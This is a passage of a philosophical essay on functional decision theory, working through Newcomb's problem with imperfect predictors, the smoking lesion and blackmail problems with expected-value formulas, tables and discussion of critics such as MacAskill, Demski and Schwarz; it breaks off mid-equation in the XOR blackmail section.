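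In the nationality case, suppose half the people who face the boxes are Scottish and half are English, and that 60% of the Scots and 40% of the English one-box. The predictor fills box B for every Scot and leaves it empty for every English person, so she is right 60% of the time. One-boxers win 600,000 dollars on average and two-boxers win 401,000, as in the second row of the table. But two-boxers do better within each nationality. Scottish two-boxers get 1,001,000 dollars and Scottish one-boxers get 1,000,000, while English two-boxers get 1,000 and English one-boxers get nothing.

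Another predictor might work out exactly what each person's decision function returns, but have a careless assistant who fills 40% of the boxes wrongly. She would also have a 60% record, and the average winnings would be the same. An FDT agent should take one box from her and both boxes from the predictor who goes by nationality, but can't tell the two apart by their overall records.

### Accepting two-boxing

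Demski suggested, in a comment on a draft, that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing against predictors like MacAskill's. Several commenters on the published article thought this was plainly right. One wrote that an English person cannot get the million, so one-boxing only puts them among the atypical English people who leave with nothing. The same commenter added that EDT might recommend two-boxing here too. An agent who knows that she is English, and that the predictor looks only at nationality, learns nothing more about box B from her own choice.

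A commenter called Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, said the agent should ask whether the predictor uses features she can control by deciding to one-box, or features like nationality that she can't. He added that the whole difficulty is turning the English story into a dependence graph. His test is easy to apply to nationality, but harder to apply to MacAskill's other predictors.

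The predictor may base its prediction on the agent's past choices in similar problems, which her own decision function produced. Just as the gym-goer links today's decision to next week's, the agent might assume that if her function returned a different output today, it would also have done so in the past, and the prediction would have been different. But here too, someone would have to add that link to the graph by hand.

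If the agent grabs the green box because she can't resist it, her decision function doesn't control her act, so advice about what the function should return doesn't help her. If she can resist, she still does better by taking both boxes, because the predictor settled on a prediction when choosing the paint.

MacAskill argues that accepting two-boxing in these cases removes much of the initial motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was simulating the agent or using some other method. One commenter disagreed, saying that one-boxing is pointless unless it is connected with the predictor's belief that the agent will one-box.

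Who is right depends on why people want to one-box. Someone who one-boxes because one-boxers end up richer on average has the same reason to do so when the predictor goes by nationality, since one-boxers then average 600,000 dollars and two-boxers 401,000. MacAskill's rejoinder works against her, and it has some force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue for FDT mainly on the grounds of how much utility its followers achieve. Someone who one-boxes because she thinks the prediction depends on how she decides can reply that the averages mix two nationalities, and that two-boxers do better within each.

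But a CDT agent makes this kind of comparison in the original problem. Among people with a full box B, two-boxers get 1,000 dollars more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people with an empty one. FDT's defenders need the arrow to justify holding nationality fixed while letting the prediction vary, and they can't derive that arrow from anyone's winnings.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a further defence, because they claim superiority for FDT only in fair problems, where the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's behaviour. They say that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how or why an agent one-boxes, as long as she does it predictably. But the predictor who goes by nationality leaves the box empty for an English person however predictably she one-boxes, so FDT can recommend two-boxing there without contradicting their claim. This defence means, however, that nobody can tell whether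 a given Newcomb problem is fair without first knowing how the predictor works.

### Widening the notion of dependence

Demski was less sure about two-boxing than his suggestion implies. He distinguished evidential Newcomb problems from functional ones and saw no reason why every evidential problem should also be functional. But he sympathized with the worry that FDT two-boxes "more than we would like", and mentioned that simplified formal versions of such theories fail when the agent can simulate the predictor. He preferred to treat MacAskill's cases as requirements for a future account of logical counterfactuals.

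Demski also sketched how such an account might connect the agent to a predictor who goes by nationality. Suppose the agent is Scottish, and 10% of Scots grew up reading a particular fairy tale that has something to do with why she two-boxes. If she one-boxed instead, perhaps those 10% would too, changing the statistics about Scots. He thought this made the connection between act and prediction much weaker, and that a change of 10% might not alter the prediction.

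With a million dollars at stake, though, a weak connection is enough to justify one-boxing. Suppose the predictor fills the box for any nationality in which most people one-box. If 45% of Scots do so now, the extra 10% would bring them to 55%, and the predictor would fill the box. By the threshold above, the agent should one-box if she thinks there is more than one chance in 1,000 that her fellow readers would turn a minority into a majority. A slightly wider notion of dependence could therefore reverse the verdict in MacAskill's case. It could also count too much as dependence, since a shared childhood influence on how people choose looks rather like the lesion that FDT agents are supposed to ignore.

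Another commenter proposed a version that hardly needs a wider notion of dependence. If Scots one-box because they are known for following FDT, then the agent and her compatriots may be computing the same function, and the predictor's statistics depend causally on what Scots do. One-boxing might then be right. To draw the graph, the modeller therefore has to know why Scots one-box, as well as that the predictor goes by nationality.

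The agent may not know how the predictor works. If she averages over graphs, as Soares and Levinstein propose, and gives the arrow a probability of *w*, her output shifts the chance of a full box by *w*(2*q* − 1). At 60% accuracy, this exceeds the threshold when *w* is above 0.5%. With the standard prizes, MacAskill's claim that FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems is therefore true only of agents who are nearly certain that the predictor hasn't modelled them. If box B could hold only 10,000 dollars, an agent facing the same predictor would two-box unless she thought the arrow more likely than not.

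### Whether the predictor stays accurate

FDT's defenders can also question whether the predictor's record applies to the agent. As one commenter observed, a predictor who goes by nationality will expect a Scot to take one box even if that Scot takes both. If everyone reasoned this way and took both boxes, she would be wrong about every Scot and right about every English person, so her accuracy would fall to 50%. On this view, the 99% in the original story is her accuracy with other people, and an FDT agent has to ask whether those people made their decisions the way the agent does.

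This is a good reply to a predictor who would say the same thing about the agent whatever the agent did. It doesn't help with a predictor stipulated to be accurate about FDT agents too. Suppose a predictor says that everyone who owns a copy of the FDT paper will one-box, and they all do. If she learned this rule by watching such people, she would have learned a different rule had the function's output been different, so the arrow from the function to her prediction is defensible. If the rule was a lucky guess, there is no arrow. The difference is whether she would still have been right if the function had returned the other act. No record can include that case, because the function never returns the other act on the same input.

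*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, defends the arrow by appealing to the predictor's reliability. It argues that to predict a calculator's answer to 34 + 42, it "seems necessary" to know what function the calculator implements. Someone who knows that it adds can work out that the answer will be 76. Similarly, a predictor who can model the agent's decision procedure can work out what the agent will do. The post concludes that, given subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor, the agent must one-box.

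That conclusion follows, but MacAskill's predictors challenge the premise, and the post doesn't discuss them. The post's calculator example doesn't establish the premise either, because someone who saw the calculator answer 34 + 42 yesterday can predict 76 today from that past behaviour, without knowing what addition is.

The post also makes a narrower assumption than Yudkowsky and Soares do. It assumes that the agent makes the same decision twice, once in the predictor's simulation and once in the real world, and that she can't tell which she is in. This makes one-boxing easier to accept but FDT less necessary. If the agent might be the simulation, her act might cause the prediction, so a CDT agent who cares about what the original wins would also have a reason to one-box. In the comments, a reader asked about a predictor that carefully analyses the agent's brain instead of simulating it.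 As far as the reader could see, FDT's advice would stay the same, but the agent would no longer have any particular reason to think she might be a copy. The case for one-boxing would then depend only on the arrow.

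## Why is the lesion not said to depend on the agent's decision?

In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent treats a correlation as depending on her decision, but in the smoking lesion problem she ignores one. Yudkowsky and Soares take this problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. In its imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but smokers get it more often because some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

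A CDT agent smokes, because smoking can't give her the lesion. An EDT agent refrains, because learning that she had smoked would make her expect cancer. An FDT agent smokes, but she also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't consistently do both, so Yudkowsky and Soares count the combination as a success for their theory.

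### Newcomb's table with new names

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with the insight that one set of probabilities fits both problems. Anyone who has written down an EDT agent's model of Newcomb's problem can turn it into a model of the smoking lesion by changing the names:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Predisposition: one-boxer or two-boxer | Lesion: absent or present |
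| Predictor: accurate or inaccurate | Luck: unlucky or lucky |
| Prediction: one-boxing or two-boxing | Cancer: no or yes |
| Box B: full or empty | Agent: alive or dead |
| Act: one-box or two-box | Act: refrain or smoke |

(The labels for luck only suit people with the lesion. Someone without it who is "unlucky" stays healthy.)

The EDT agent's calculations stay the same, so she expects 990,000 dollars from refraining and 11,000 from smoking. A CDT agent can also keep her causal graph. Her act causes neither the prediction nor the cancer, so in both problems she picks the act that brings the extra 1,000 dollars.

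An FDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem "cannot be re-used" for the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the arrow from the output of the agent's decision function to her act, but draw none from that output to the cancer, which takes the place of the prediction. They call the correlation merely statistical because the cancer is "not evaluating the agent's future decisions". The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Smoking Lesion* states, without giving a reason, that the agent's decision procedure doesn't influence whether she gets cancer.

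Most readers will agree with this judgement, but whether something evaluates a function isn't quite the right test of dependence. The scribe in Paris doesn't evaluate 6288 + 1048, but what she writes depends on the sum because she copies the display. To leave out the arrow, the modeller has to believe that neither the lesion nor the cancer computes the agent's function, represents it, or results from its output. In the story, smoking doesn't cause the cancer, and readers supply the other assumptions from what they know about arteries.

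*Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post from December 2019, asks why people so easily judge that the lesion does not depend on the decision. The post makes both correlations perfect and places the lesion outside the core of the brain, which it affects through hormones. The lesion then causes both the smoking and the cancer, much as the agent's brain in Newcomb's problem causes both her choice and the prediction. Yet when people imagine a non-smoker smoking, they still imagine her without the lesion, whereas when they imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, they change her brain and the prediction too.

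The post explains this partly by how tight each connection is. It's hard to imagine a brain and its decision not matching, but easy to imagine that the hormones never arrive. The post also appeals to "socio-linguistic conventions" about what counts as the same problem. A predictor who doesn't predict the agent seems to contradict the story, whereas a lesion that doesn't affect her behaviour still seems to fit it, because the lesion can still give her cancer.

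If that's right, the missing arrow is partly due to how people read stories. FDT's defenders can answer that they intervene on a function, not a brain, so it doesn't matter which links are easy to imagine cutting. But they still have to say which parts of the body carry out the function, and the post made this easy by keeping the lesion separate from those parts.

### Two utility functions

Besides leaving out an arrow from the decision to the lesion, the model has to let the lesion make some difference to what FDT agents do. If they all had the same goals and ran the same function, they would all smoke, with or without the lesion, and smoking would no longer correlate with cancer among them.

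Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume two utility functions. People with the lesion have one called *U*<sub>S</sub>, on which smoking is worth 1,000 dollars. People without it have *U*<sub>R</sub>, on which smoking is worth minus one dollar. Two utility functions make two models of the world, and equation (4) run on two models amounts to two decision functions. Write *s* for the output of the function that goes with the lesion and *r* for the output of the other. The lesion settles which output controls the act:

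$$\mathrm{ACT}(\text{lesion}, s, r) = s \qquad \mathrm{ACT}(\text{no lesion}, s, r) = r$$

They also stipulate that the agent can't tell which of the two functions she is running.

Take an agent who in fact has the lesion. Let *p* be the probability she gives to having it, and *q* the probability she gives to *r* being "smoke". She intervenes on *s*, and since no arrow leads from *s* to the lesion, *p* stays put. If she has the lesion, her 1% chance of escaping cancer is worth 10,000 dollars, and she gets 1,000 more if *s* is "smoke". If she doesn't have it, her 99% chance is worth 990,000 dollars, and *s* makes no difference to what she does. So

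$$\mathbb{E}(\text{smoke}) = p(10{,}000 + 1{,}000) + (1-p)(990{,}000 + 1{,}000q)$$

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{refrain}) = p(10{,}000) + (1-p)(990{,}000 + 1{,}000q)$$

Smoking wins by 1,000*p* dollars. With *p* at one half and *q* at zero, it is worth 500,500 dollars against 500,000 for refraining.

An agent without the lesion runs the same calculation with *U*<sub>R</sub>, finds that smoking would leave her slightly worse off, and refrains, so zero is the correct value of *q*. FDT agents therefore smoke only if they have the lesion. The smokers average 11,000 dollars and the refrainers 990,000, the same as two-boxers and one-boxers respectively. Someone who one-boxes because one-boxers are richer has the same reason to refrain here.

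Yudkowsky and Soares would instead compare groups that follow different theories. If half of each group has the lesion, FDT agents average 500,500 dollars, and a group in which everyone refrains averages 500,000. That seems to me the right comparison, but only because both groups have the same share of lesions, and giving them the same share assumes that the lesion doesn't depend on how one decides.

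The model contains another dependence judgement that is easy to miss. Setting *s* leaves *q* unchanged, even though the outputs *s* and *r* come from the same equation, run on inputs that differ only in the value of smoking. Someone who thought the two functions similar enough to vary together would link them, which would raise the advantage of smoking from 1,000*p* dollars to 1,000 dollars but wouldn't change the verdict here.

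### The same equation with the arrow added

If someone ignores Yudkowsky and Soares's advice and reuses the FDT agent's graph from Newcomb's problem, changing only the names, the graph has an arrow from the output of the agent's function to the cancer. The expected values are then the same as in Newcomb's problem, with 990,000 dollars for refraining and 11,000 for smoking. Equation (4) can be applied to this graph as easily as to the other one, and an agent who uses this graph refrains.

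She may have to refrain even if she thinks the arrow is unlikely. Suppose she averages over the two simple graphs, as Soares and Levinstein propose, and gives the one with the arrow a probability of *w*. Smoking is better by 1,000 dollars without the arrow, and refraining is better by 979,000 with it, so she should refrain if *w* is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. These lopsided stakes protected the FDT verdict against doubts about the arrow in Newcomb's problem, but they work against it in the smoking lesion, because she should smoke only if she is about 99.9% sure that her cancer doesn't depend on her decision function.

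### An agent who doesn't know what she wants

In the two-utility model, the agent must not know her own desires, because otherwise the tickle defence would apply. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this argument on behalf of EDT, and Schwarz explains it in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, so the agent can already infer whether she probably has the lesion from whether she feels the urge. Smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so an EDT agent can smoke.

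Schwarz doubts that a rational agent must know her own desires. Decision theory only requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, which she could do without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that she would learn her desires by deliberating, since she becomes confident that she'll smoke as she makes up her mind to do it. Schwarz replies that she would learn them too late. While she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news, and once she is certain, EDT can no longer assign a value to refraining.

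Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that the problem looks contrived once fully formalized. They add that it is unfair to EDT, because the EDT agent's probabilities are false. If she lives among EDT agents, none of them smoke, so smoking can't correlate with the lesion. Her probabilities could be accurate only if, without knowing it, she lived among people who decide differently from her. They call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

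Demski also considers the original smoking lesion problem ill-posed, and tries to repair it in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He imagines robots with two modules. One holds the robot's beliefs but has no information about its utility function, while the other uses the beliefs and the utility function to choose acts. Half the robots value smoking at +10, the other half at −1, and all value destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the serial numbers of the robots that like smoking, and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes.

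EDT robots can't all refrain, because then smoking wouldn't be evidence of anything and the smoke-lovers would start. They can't all follow their tastes either, because then smoking would be a near-certain sign of being on the list. Demski gives each robot a tiny chance of acting at random and finds that the smoke-lovers settle on smoking slightly more often than random action alone would make them. With his numbers, they smoke about one and a half times as often as the others, so smoking raises the probability of destruction by ten percentage points, which exactly cancels the pleasure. CDT smoke-lovers smoke, which seems right, since refraining wouldn't save any of them.

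Demski concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent. His repair does give a correlation that EDT agents themselves would produce. He also stipulates the answer to the dependence question, because the hunter selects by serial number regardless of who smokes.

In the comments, Johannes Treutlein argued against CDT using a version of the same setup in which a smoke-lover doesn't mind being destroyed. Smoking is worth +10 to it if the hunter destroys it, but −90 if it survives and falls ill. Under CDT, a smoke-lover that thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 from smoking, so it refrains. Yet every smoke-lover is on the list and would gain 10 by smoking. Another commenter defended CDT's caution because the robot has no access to the fact that would make smoking safe.

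Yudkowsky and Soares's two-function graph gives a different answer from CDT here. The smoke-lover intervenes on *s*, which controls its act only if it is a smoke-lover. It expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from smoking and 0 from refraining, so it smokes. A modeller who gave both kinds of robot a single output node would get −40 again. The lesion doesn't depend on the output in either graph, so people who agree on that can still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about which function the agent is running.

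### Lesions that interfere with reasoning

So far the lesion has worked through desire, but the philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. As Schwarz reports, Ahmed answers that the agent then really chooses between not smoking and trying to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. An FDT graph already has separate nodes for the agent's output and her act, so the modeller only needs to add an arrow from the gene to the act. The gene still isn't downstream of the output, and an FDT agent tries to smoke.

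A lesion that biases deliberation, for example by making bad arguments for smoking look good, is harder to model. It can't change what a given function returns on a given input, any more than a cosmic ray can change 6288 + 1048. If the modeller instead says that the lesion changes which function the brain carries out, then people with the lesion may not be running FDT, and an FDT agent who knows how she reasons can infer that she lacks the lesion, and therefore smoke. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argued that the question becomes ill defined if the lesion affects the ability to reason, since the agent may be unable to carry out some of the strategies she is comparing.

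The modeller could also treat having the lesion as depending partly on how one decides, as Soares and Levinstein did with psychopathy in Psychopath Button. This would add an arrow from the output to the lesion, and the agent would refrain from smoking. Treating a lesion this way is strange if it is in an artery, but less strange if it is in the circuits that weigh up reasons. On the account in *Counterfactuals*, the link between that kind of lesion and the decision would no longer be easy to cut.

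*Alien Implant*, another LessWrong post, describes a case in which the direction of causation is unknown. People have a device in their brains with a dial in one of two positions. Everyone with the dial in the first position smokes and dies of cancer, and everyone with it in the second does neither. Scientists guess that the device either detects people's choices or causes them. *Alien Implant* argues that not smoking is the better choice either way, since those who don't smoke live. A commenter objects that if the device only causes choices, deciding not to smoke doesn't affect the dial.

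What an FDT agent should do depends on the critic's distinction. If the device reads her decision process, the dial depends on her output and she should refrain from smoking. If the device instead produces her choice, the dial is among the causes of that choice, and the case is a smoking lesion. The records of who smoked and who died would be the same in both cases.

### One rule and two graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "a single compact decision criterion" prescribes both one-boxing and smoking. Equation (4) does prescribe both, but they apply it to a different graph in each problem. If the smoking lesion had a graph like the one for Newcomb's problem, the same equation would prescribe refraining. CDT's equation would also prescribe both one-boxing and smoking if its graphs had an arrow from the act to the prediction and none from the act to the cancer. CDT's defenders reject the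 first arrow because they think it misdescribes causation. FDT adds a reason to allow a similar arrow, and that reason has to come from the account of subjunctive dependence.

They do have an independent argument that the two problems differ, since a CDT agent would gladly commit in advance to one-boxing but not to refraining from smoking. They also have a fair point against the tickle defence. The version of EDT that uses it to recommend smoking also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it gives only one of the two answers they want.

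Their advice to abandon the smoking lesion still weakens their case for FDT. In their abstract, they cite the problem as a case where FDT achieves more utility than EDT, and they use EDT's poor performance there to answer the charge that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational agents. If EDT can "rightfully claim abuse", as they put it, they can't safely use the problem for either purpose. They have other cases against EDT, but only the smoking lesion has the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem, so it shows most plainly how much the graph contributes.

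### From a physical cause to a full predictor

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no sharp line separates lesions from predictors. He imagines a physical process S, something like the lesion, that tends to make people one-box and to put money in the opaque box. If S does this by itself, an FDT agent takes both boxes. But S could instead work through another agent, who fills the box if she sees that S will make the person one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders will then want one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that a go-between should matter so much, especially as she might understand only part of what she is doing, or nothing at all. In a second version, he makes S gradually more complicated and agent-like until it amounts to a predictor. At some point in that series, FDT's advice must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing because of a tiny physical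 change.

Vaniver rejected the presumption about the go-between. In the simplest graph he could draw, S is upstream of the agent's decision whether or not anyone looks at S, so the agent takes both boxes in either case. This works if the go-between only knows that people with S tend to one-box, like the predictor who goes by nationality. But if the go-between works out how the agent will reason under the influence of S, she is representing the agent's decision function, and her prediction depends on that function. MacAskill's description allows either kind of go-between. Vaniver's reply shows that it doesn't matter whether the go-between is an agent, but it doesn't answer the second version of the objection, because S could gradually come to represent the function.

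Several commenters accept that the jump occurs but deny that it is a problem. Vaniver compared it to choosing between two hotels. If one keeps raising its price by imperceptible amounts, the traveller eventually switches to the other. Demski made the same point about expected utility in general, and added that a CDT agent who is unsure which of two causal structures she faces will also switch abruptly as the odds shift. Another commenter got the same result by imagining varying the probability that a case is a smoking lesion rather than a Newcomb problem.

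These replies explain an abrupt change in what the agent does. In the hotel example, though, the traveller is almost indifferent between the options when switching. The FDT agent is not, if dependence is all or nothing. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars on one side of the line, and one-boxing is better by 979,000 dollars on the other, even though the two cases are nearly identical. For an agent unsure where the line falls, the difference in value would change gradually, but for an agent who knew exactly where it fell, the change would still be abrupt.

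Dependence that comes in degrees would remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares give some support to this idea when they write that an imperfect model leaves the interdependence between predictor and agent "weakened, but not eliminated". Let *d* be how far the chance of a full box would shift if the agent's function returned one-boxing instead of two-boxing. One-boxing is then better by 1,000,000*d* − 1,000 dollars, which grows smoothly along the series:

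| Shift *d*, in percentage points | Advantage of one-boxing, in dollars |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 99,000 |
| 98 | 979,000 |

Her choice still switches at 0.1 points, but there she loses nothing by choosing either way, as with the hotels.

It is hard to say what *d* is for something halfway between a lesion and a predictor. It has to measure how much of the correlation between S and one-boxing would follow a change in the function's output, and this requires the missing theory of similar algorithms. The strength of the correlation can't be used instead, because it could be 99% throughout the series. A very small *d* is also enough to change the agent's choice. With the smoking lesion's payoffs, an FDT agent smokes only if the lesion's *d* is below 0.1 points, so anyone who lets dependence come in degrees has to explain why an ordinary lesion's *d* is zero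 and not just very small.

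## What must a blackmail story stipulate before refusing to pay is the best choice?

In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, the dispute is over whether something the agent can't see, such as the contents of a box or the state of an artery, depends on her decision. The blackmail problems raise the same question about a letter she is already holding. An FDT agent refuses to pay because she reasons that if her decision function returned "refuse", the letter would probably not have come. Whether this reasoning makes sense depends on how the blackmailer decides whom to threaten.

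### A program that only payment can stop

Yudkowsky and Soares take the mechanical blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the only way to stop it is for the agent to wire the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, and she can predict the agent perfectly. She runs the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the blackmail letter, which the program sends automatically. In the problem, the agent receives the letter.

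CDT and EDT agents pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she threatens them. Both agents would pay in advance for a way to commit themselves to refusing. An FDT agent refuses without such a commitment.

The agent's graph has one node for what her function returns when she sees a letter and another for what it returns when she sees none. An arrow from the first node to the blackmailer's decision represents the judgement that the decision depends on that output. The blackmailer's decision then determines which of the two outputs controls her act. An agent who has read the letter intervenes on the first node. If she sets it to "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and she loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", the blackmailer doesn't run the program, so she gets no letter and loses nothing.

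She therefore judges refusing by a scenario in which she never gets to refuse. Schwarz objects that this can't be what anyone means by "if she were to refuse", because, trivially, if she were to refuse, she would refuse. He adds that this reading conflicts with the theorem by Joyce that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT.

### What the letter tells her

An FDT agent uses the letter only to determine which node she sets, and doesn't take it as given when she compares her options. MacAskill thought this would make FDT ignore ordinary evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that if she follows FDT using her prior beliefs, she will choose avocado.

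Demski replied that UDT chooses a response to each state of information, and that, judged by the prior, "take hummus on finding that you like hummus" does better than "take avocado on finding that you like hummus". The same is true for an FDT agent who switches nodes. Her output on finding that she likes hummus doesn't affect whether she likes it, so it only matters in the cases where she does, and in those cases hummus is better.

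For mechanical blackmail, let *t*<sub>a</sub> be the chance that the letter comes if her function's response to it is *a*, and let *L*<sub>a</sub> be what that response costs once the letter has come. She compares

$$\text{expected loss from } a = t_a \times L_a$$

with a loss of 1,000 dollars for paying and 1,000,000 for refusing. If the letter doesn't depend on her output, *t* is the same for both responses and cancels out, so she may as well take the letter as given and pay. With the arrow, refusing is better when

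$$\frac{t_{\text{refuse}}}{t_{\text{pay}}} < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$$

People who would pay have to be more than a thousand times as likely to get the letter as people who would refuse.

### How often the blackmailer may be wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. They assume that an agent who would pay always gets the letter, and that one who would refuse gets it with probability 0.0009. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so the agent refuses. The two costs are equal at an error rate of 0.1%. They say that she pays at an error rate of 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%. Refusing costs only $110 on average at 0.011%, so she would still refuse. At 0.11% it costs $1,100, so she pays.

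The break-even rate is the demand divided by the damage, so it varies a great deal from one threat to another:

| Demand | Damage if she refuses | Refusing is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 99% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| $1 | $100,000 | 0.001% |

The first and last rows come from an October 2022 comment on Schwarz's post. Schwarz had described a victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1, and had said that FDT recommends not paying. The commenter objected that if the blackmailer is fallible, FDT recommends paying a small enough demand. Schwarz agreed that it might, but replied that if the blackmailer is reliable enough, FDT recommends refusing even the $1 demand. Both are right, since with damage of $100,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000.

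Refusing to pay is the best choice only if the blackmailer is less than a thousandth as likely to threaten someone who would refuse as someone who would pay. The blackmailer must therefore hardly ever threaten a refuser. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor could be barely better than chance, because the choice depended on the difference between two probabilities rather than their ratio.

The story has to give the blackmailer's error rate for people who would refuse, because her overall error rate can be low even if she is always wrong about them. Suppose 99.95% of people pay blackmailers, and she predicts that everyone will pay. She is wrong only 0.05% of the time, which is below the break-even rate, but anyone who refuses her is certain to lose $1,000,000. Another commenter on Schwarz's post observed that under FDT the story must also say how and why she goes wrong, whereas CDT can treat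 a predictor as a black box.

### Threats that come regardless

A blackmailer can profit by threatening everyone. She gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $1,000,000 for each who refuses, so she comes out ahead as long as fewer than one person in 1,001 refuses. If 99.95% of people pay, she makes about $500 per letter. Because she threatens everyone, the agent's function doesn't affect whether the letter comes. The graph therefore has no arrow from the function to the blackmailer's decision, and paying is the best choice under equation (4).

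Suppose the agent gives probability *w* to a blackmailer who predicts her perfectly and threatens her only if she would pay, and 1 − *w* to one who threatens everyone. Paying costs $1,000 in either case, and refusing costs (1 − *w*) × $1,000,000 on average, so she should refuse only if *w* is above 99.9%. Small doubts about whether the prediction depends on her choice hardly mattered in Newcomb's problem, but here a doubt of just over one in a thousand makes paying the better choice.

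The graph could also regain its arrow from FDT's output to the blackmailer's threat through other people's choices. Suppose one person in 500 follows FDT, and the blackmailer tracks how many people refuse. If FDT returned "refuse", 0.2% of people would refuse, threats would lose her money, and she would stop making them. The agent should then refuse, at least if the blackmailer would have learned this before writing to the agent. MacAskill's predictor who bases predictions on nationality raises the same problem. Whoever draws the graph has to decide how many other people run the agent's function, and whether the blackmailer's habits respond to what they do.

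### A blackmailer who chooses her rule

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer threatens those she expects to pay, whatever the agent is like. The story doesn't say that she would switch to another rule if it paid better, but a clever blackmailer might. Suppose she can either threaten only predicted payers or bind herself to threaten regardless, and the agent can either refuse everyone or make an exception for blackmailers who threaten regardless. The sums above seem to recommend making the exception. The blackmailer's result comes first in each cell, in dollars:

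| | Agent refuses everyone | Agent pays those who threaten regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens only predicted payers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatens regardless | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | +1,000, −1,000 |

If the blackmailer chooses her rule by predicting the agent's policy, the agent should always refuse, because paying blackmailers who threaten regardless of that policy would give her a reason to do the same. If she has already committed to threatening regardless, and the agent's policy responds to that commitment, the agent should pay. Each does best when the other adapts. If both adapt, her rule and the agent's policy depend on each other, so tracing the effects of the agent's output leads back to that output.

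Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by giving the blackmailer a fixed rule. They say in footnotes that their preferred version of FDT chooses a whole policy, a mapping from observations to acts, and that as far as they can tell this matters only in problems with several agents. Choosing a policy would let the agent weigh up the exception in the table, but it wouldn't settle who adapts to whom. Their conclusion that FDT agents avoid "giving other agents an incentive to extort them" therefore holds for blackmailers who follow the fixed rule, but applying it to a blackmailer who can choose her rule requires a further judgement about dependence.

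### A letter about termites

In the XOR blackmail problem, which also comes from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the rumour is false and the agent will pay, or the rumour is true and the agent won't pay. (XOR means "one or the other but not both".) The letter explains all this. Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that the predictor never errs.

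In the FDT agent's graph, the output of her function on seeing the letter has an arrow to the predictor's decision to send it. The termites have an arrow to that decision too, but there is none from the output to the termites. This gives four cases:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Function returns "pay" | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| Function returns "refuse" | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 |

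Let *p* be her prior probability of having termites. Then

$$\text{loss from paying} = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p) \qquad \text{loss from refusing} = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

and refusing is better by 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars. If *p* is 10%, that is $900. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying can't remove termites. An EDT agent pays, because once she has the letter, paying would be proof that her house is sound. The tickle defence doesn't help her as it did with the smoking lesion, since she pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly.

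The story ties together the agent's response, the termites, the letter and the predictor's accuracy, so nobody can imagine a different response without changing at least one of the others. Suppose the agent has termites, holds the letter and refuses to pay. To work out what would have happened if she had paid, an EDT agent imagines that she had no termites, a CDT agent imagines that the infallible predictor made a mistake, and an FDT agent imagines that the letter never came.

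An arrow from her output to the termites would reverse FDT's verdict. Let *p*<sub>pay</sub> and *p*<sub>refuse</sub> be the chances of termites given each output. Paying is then better when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,(p_{\text{refuse}} - p_{\text{pay}}) > 1{,}000\,(1 - p_{\text{pay}})$$

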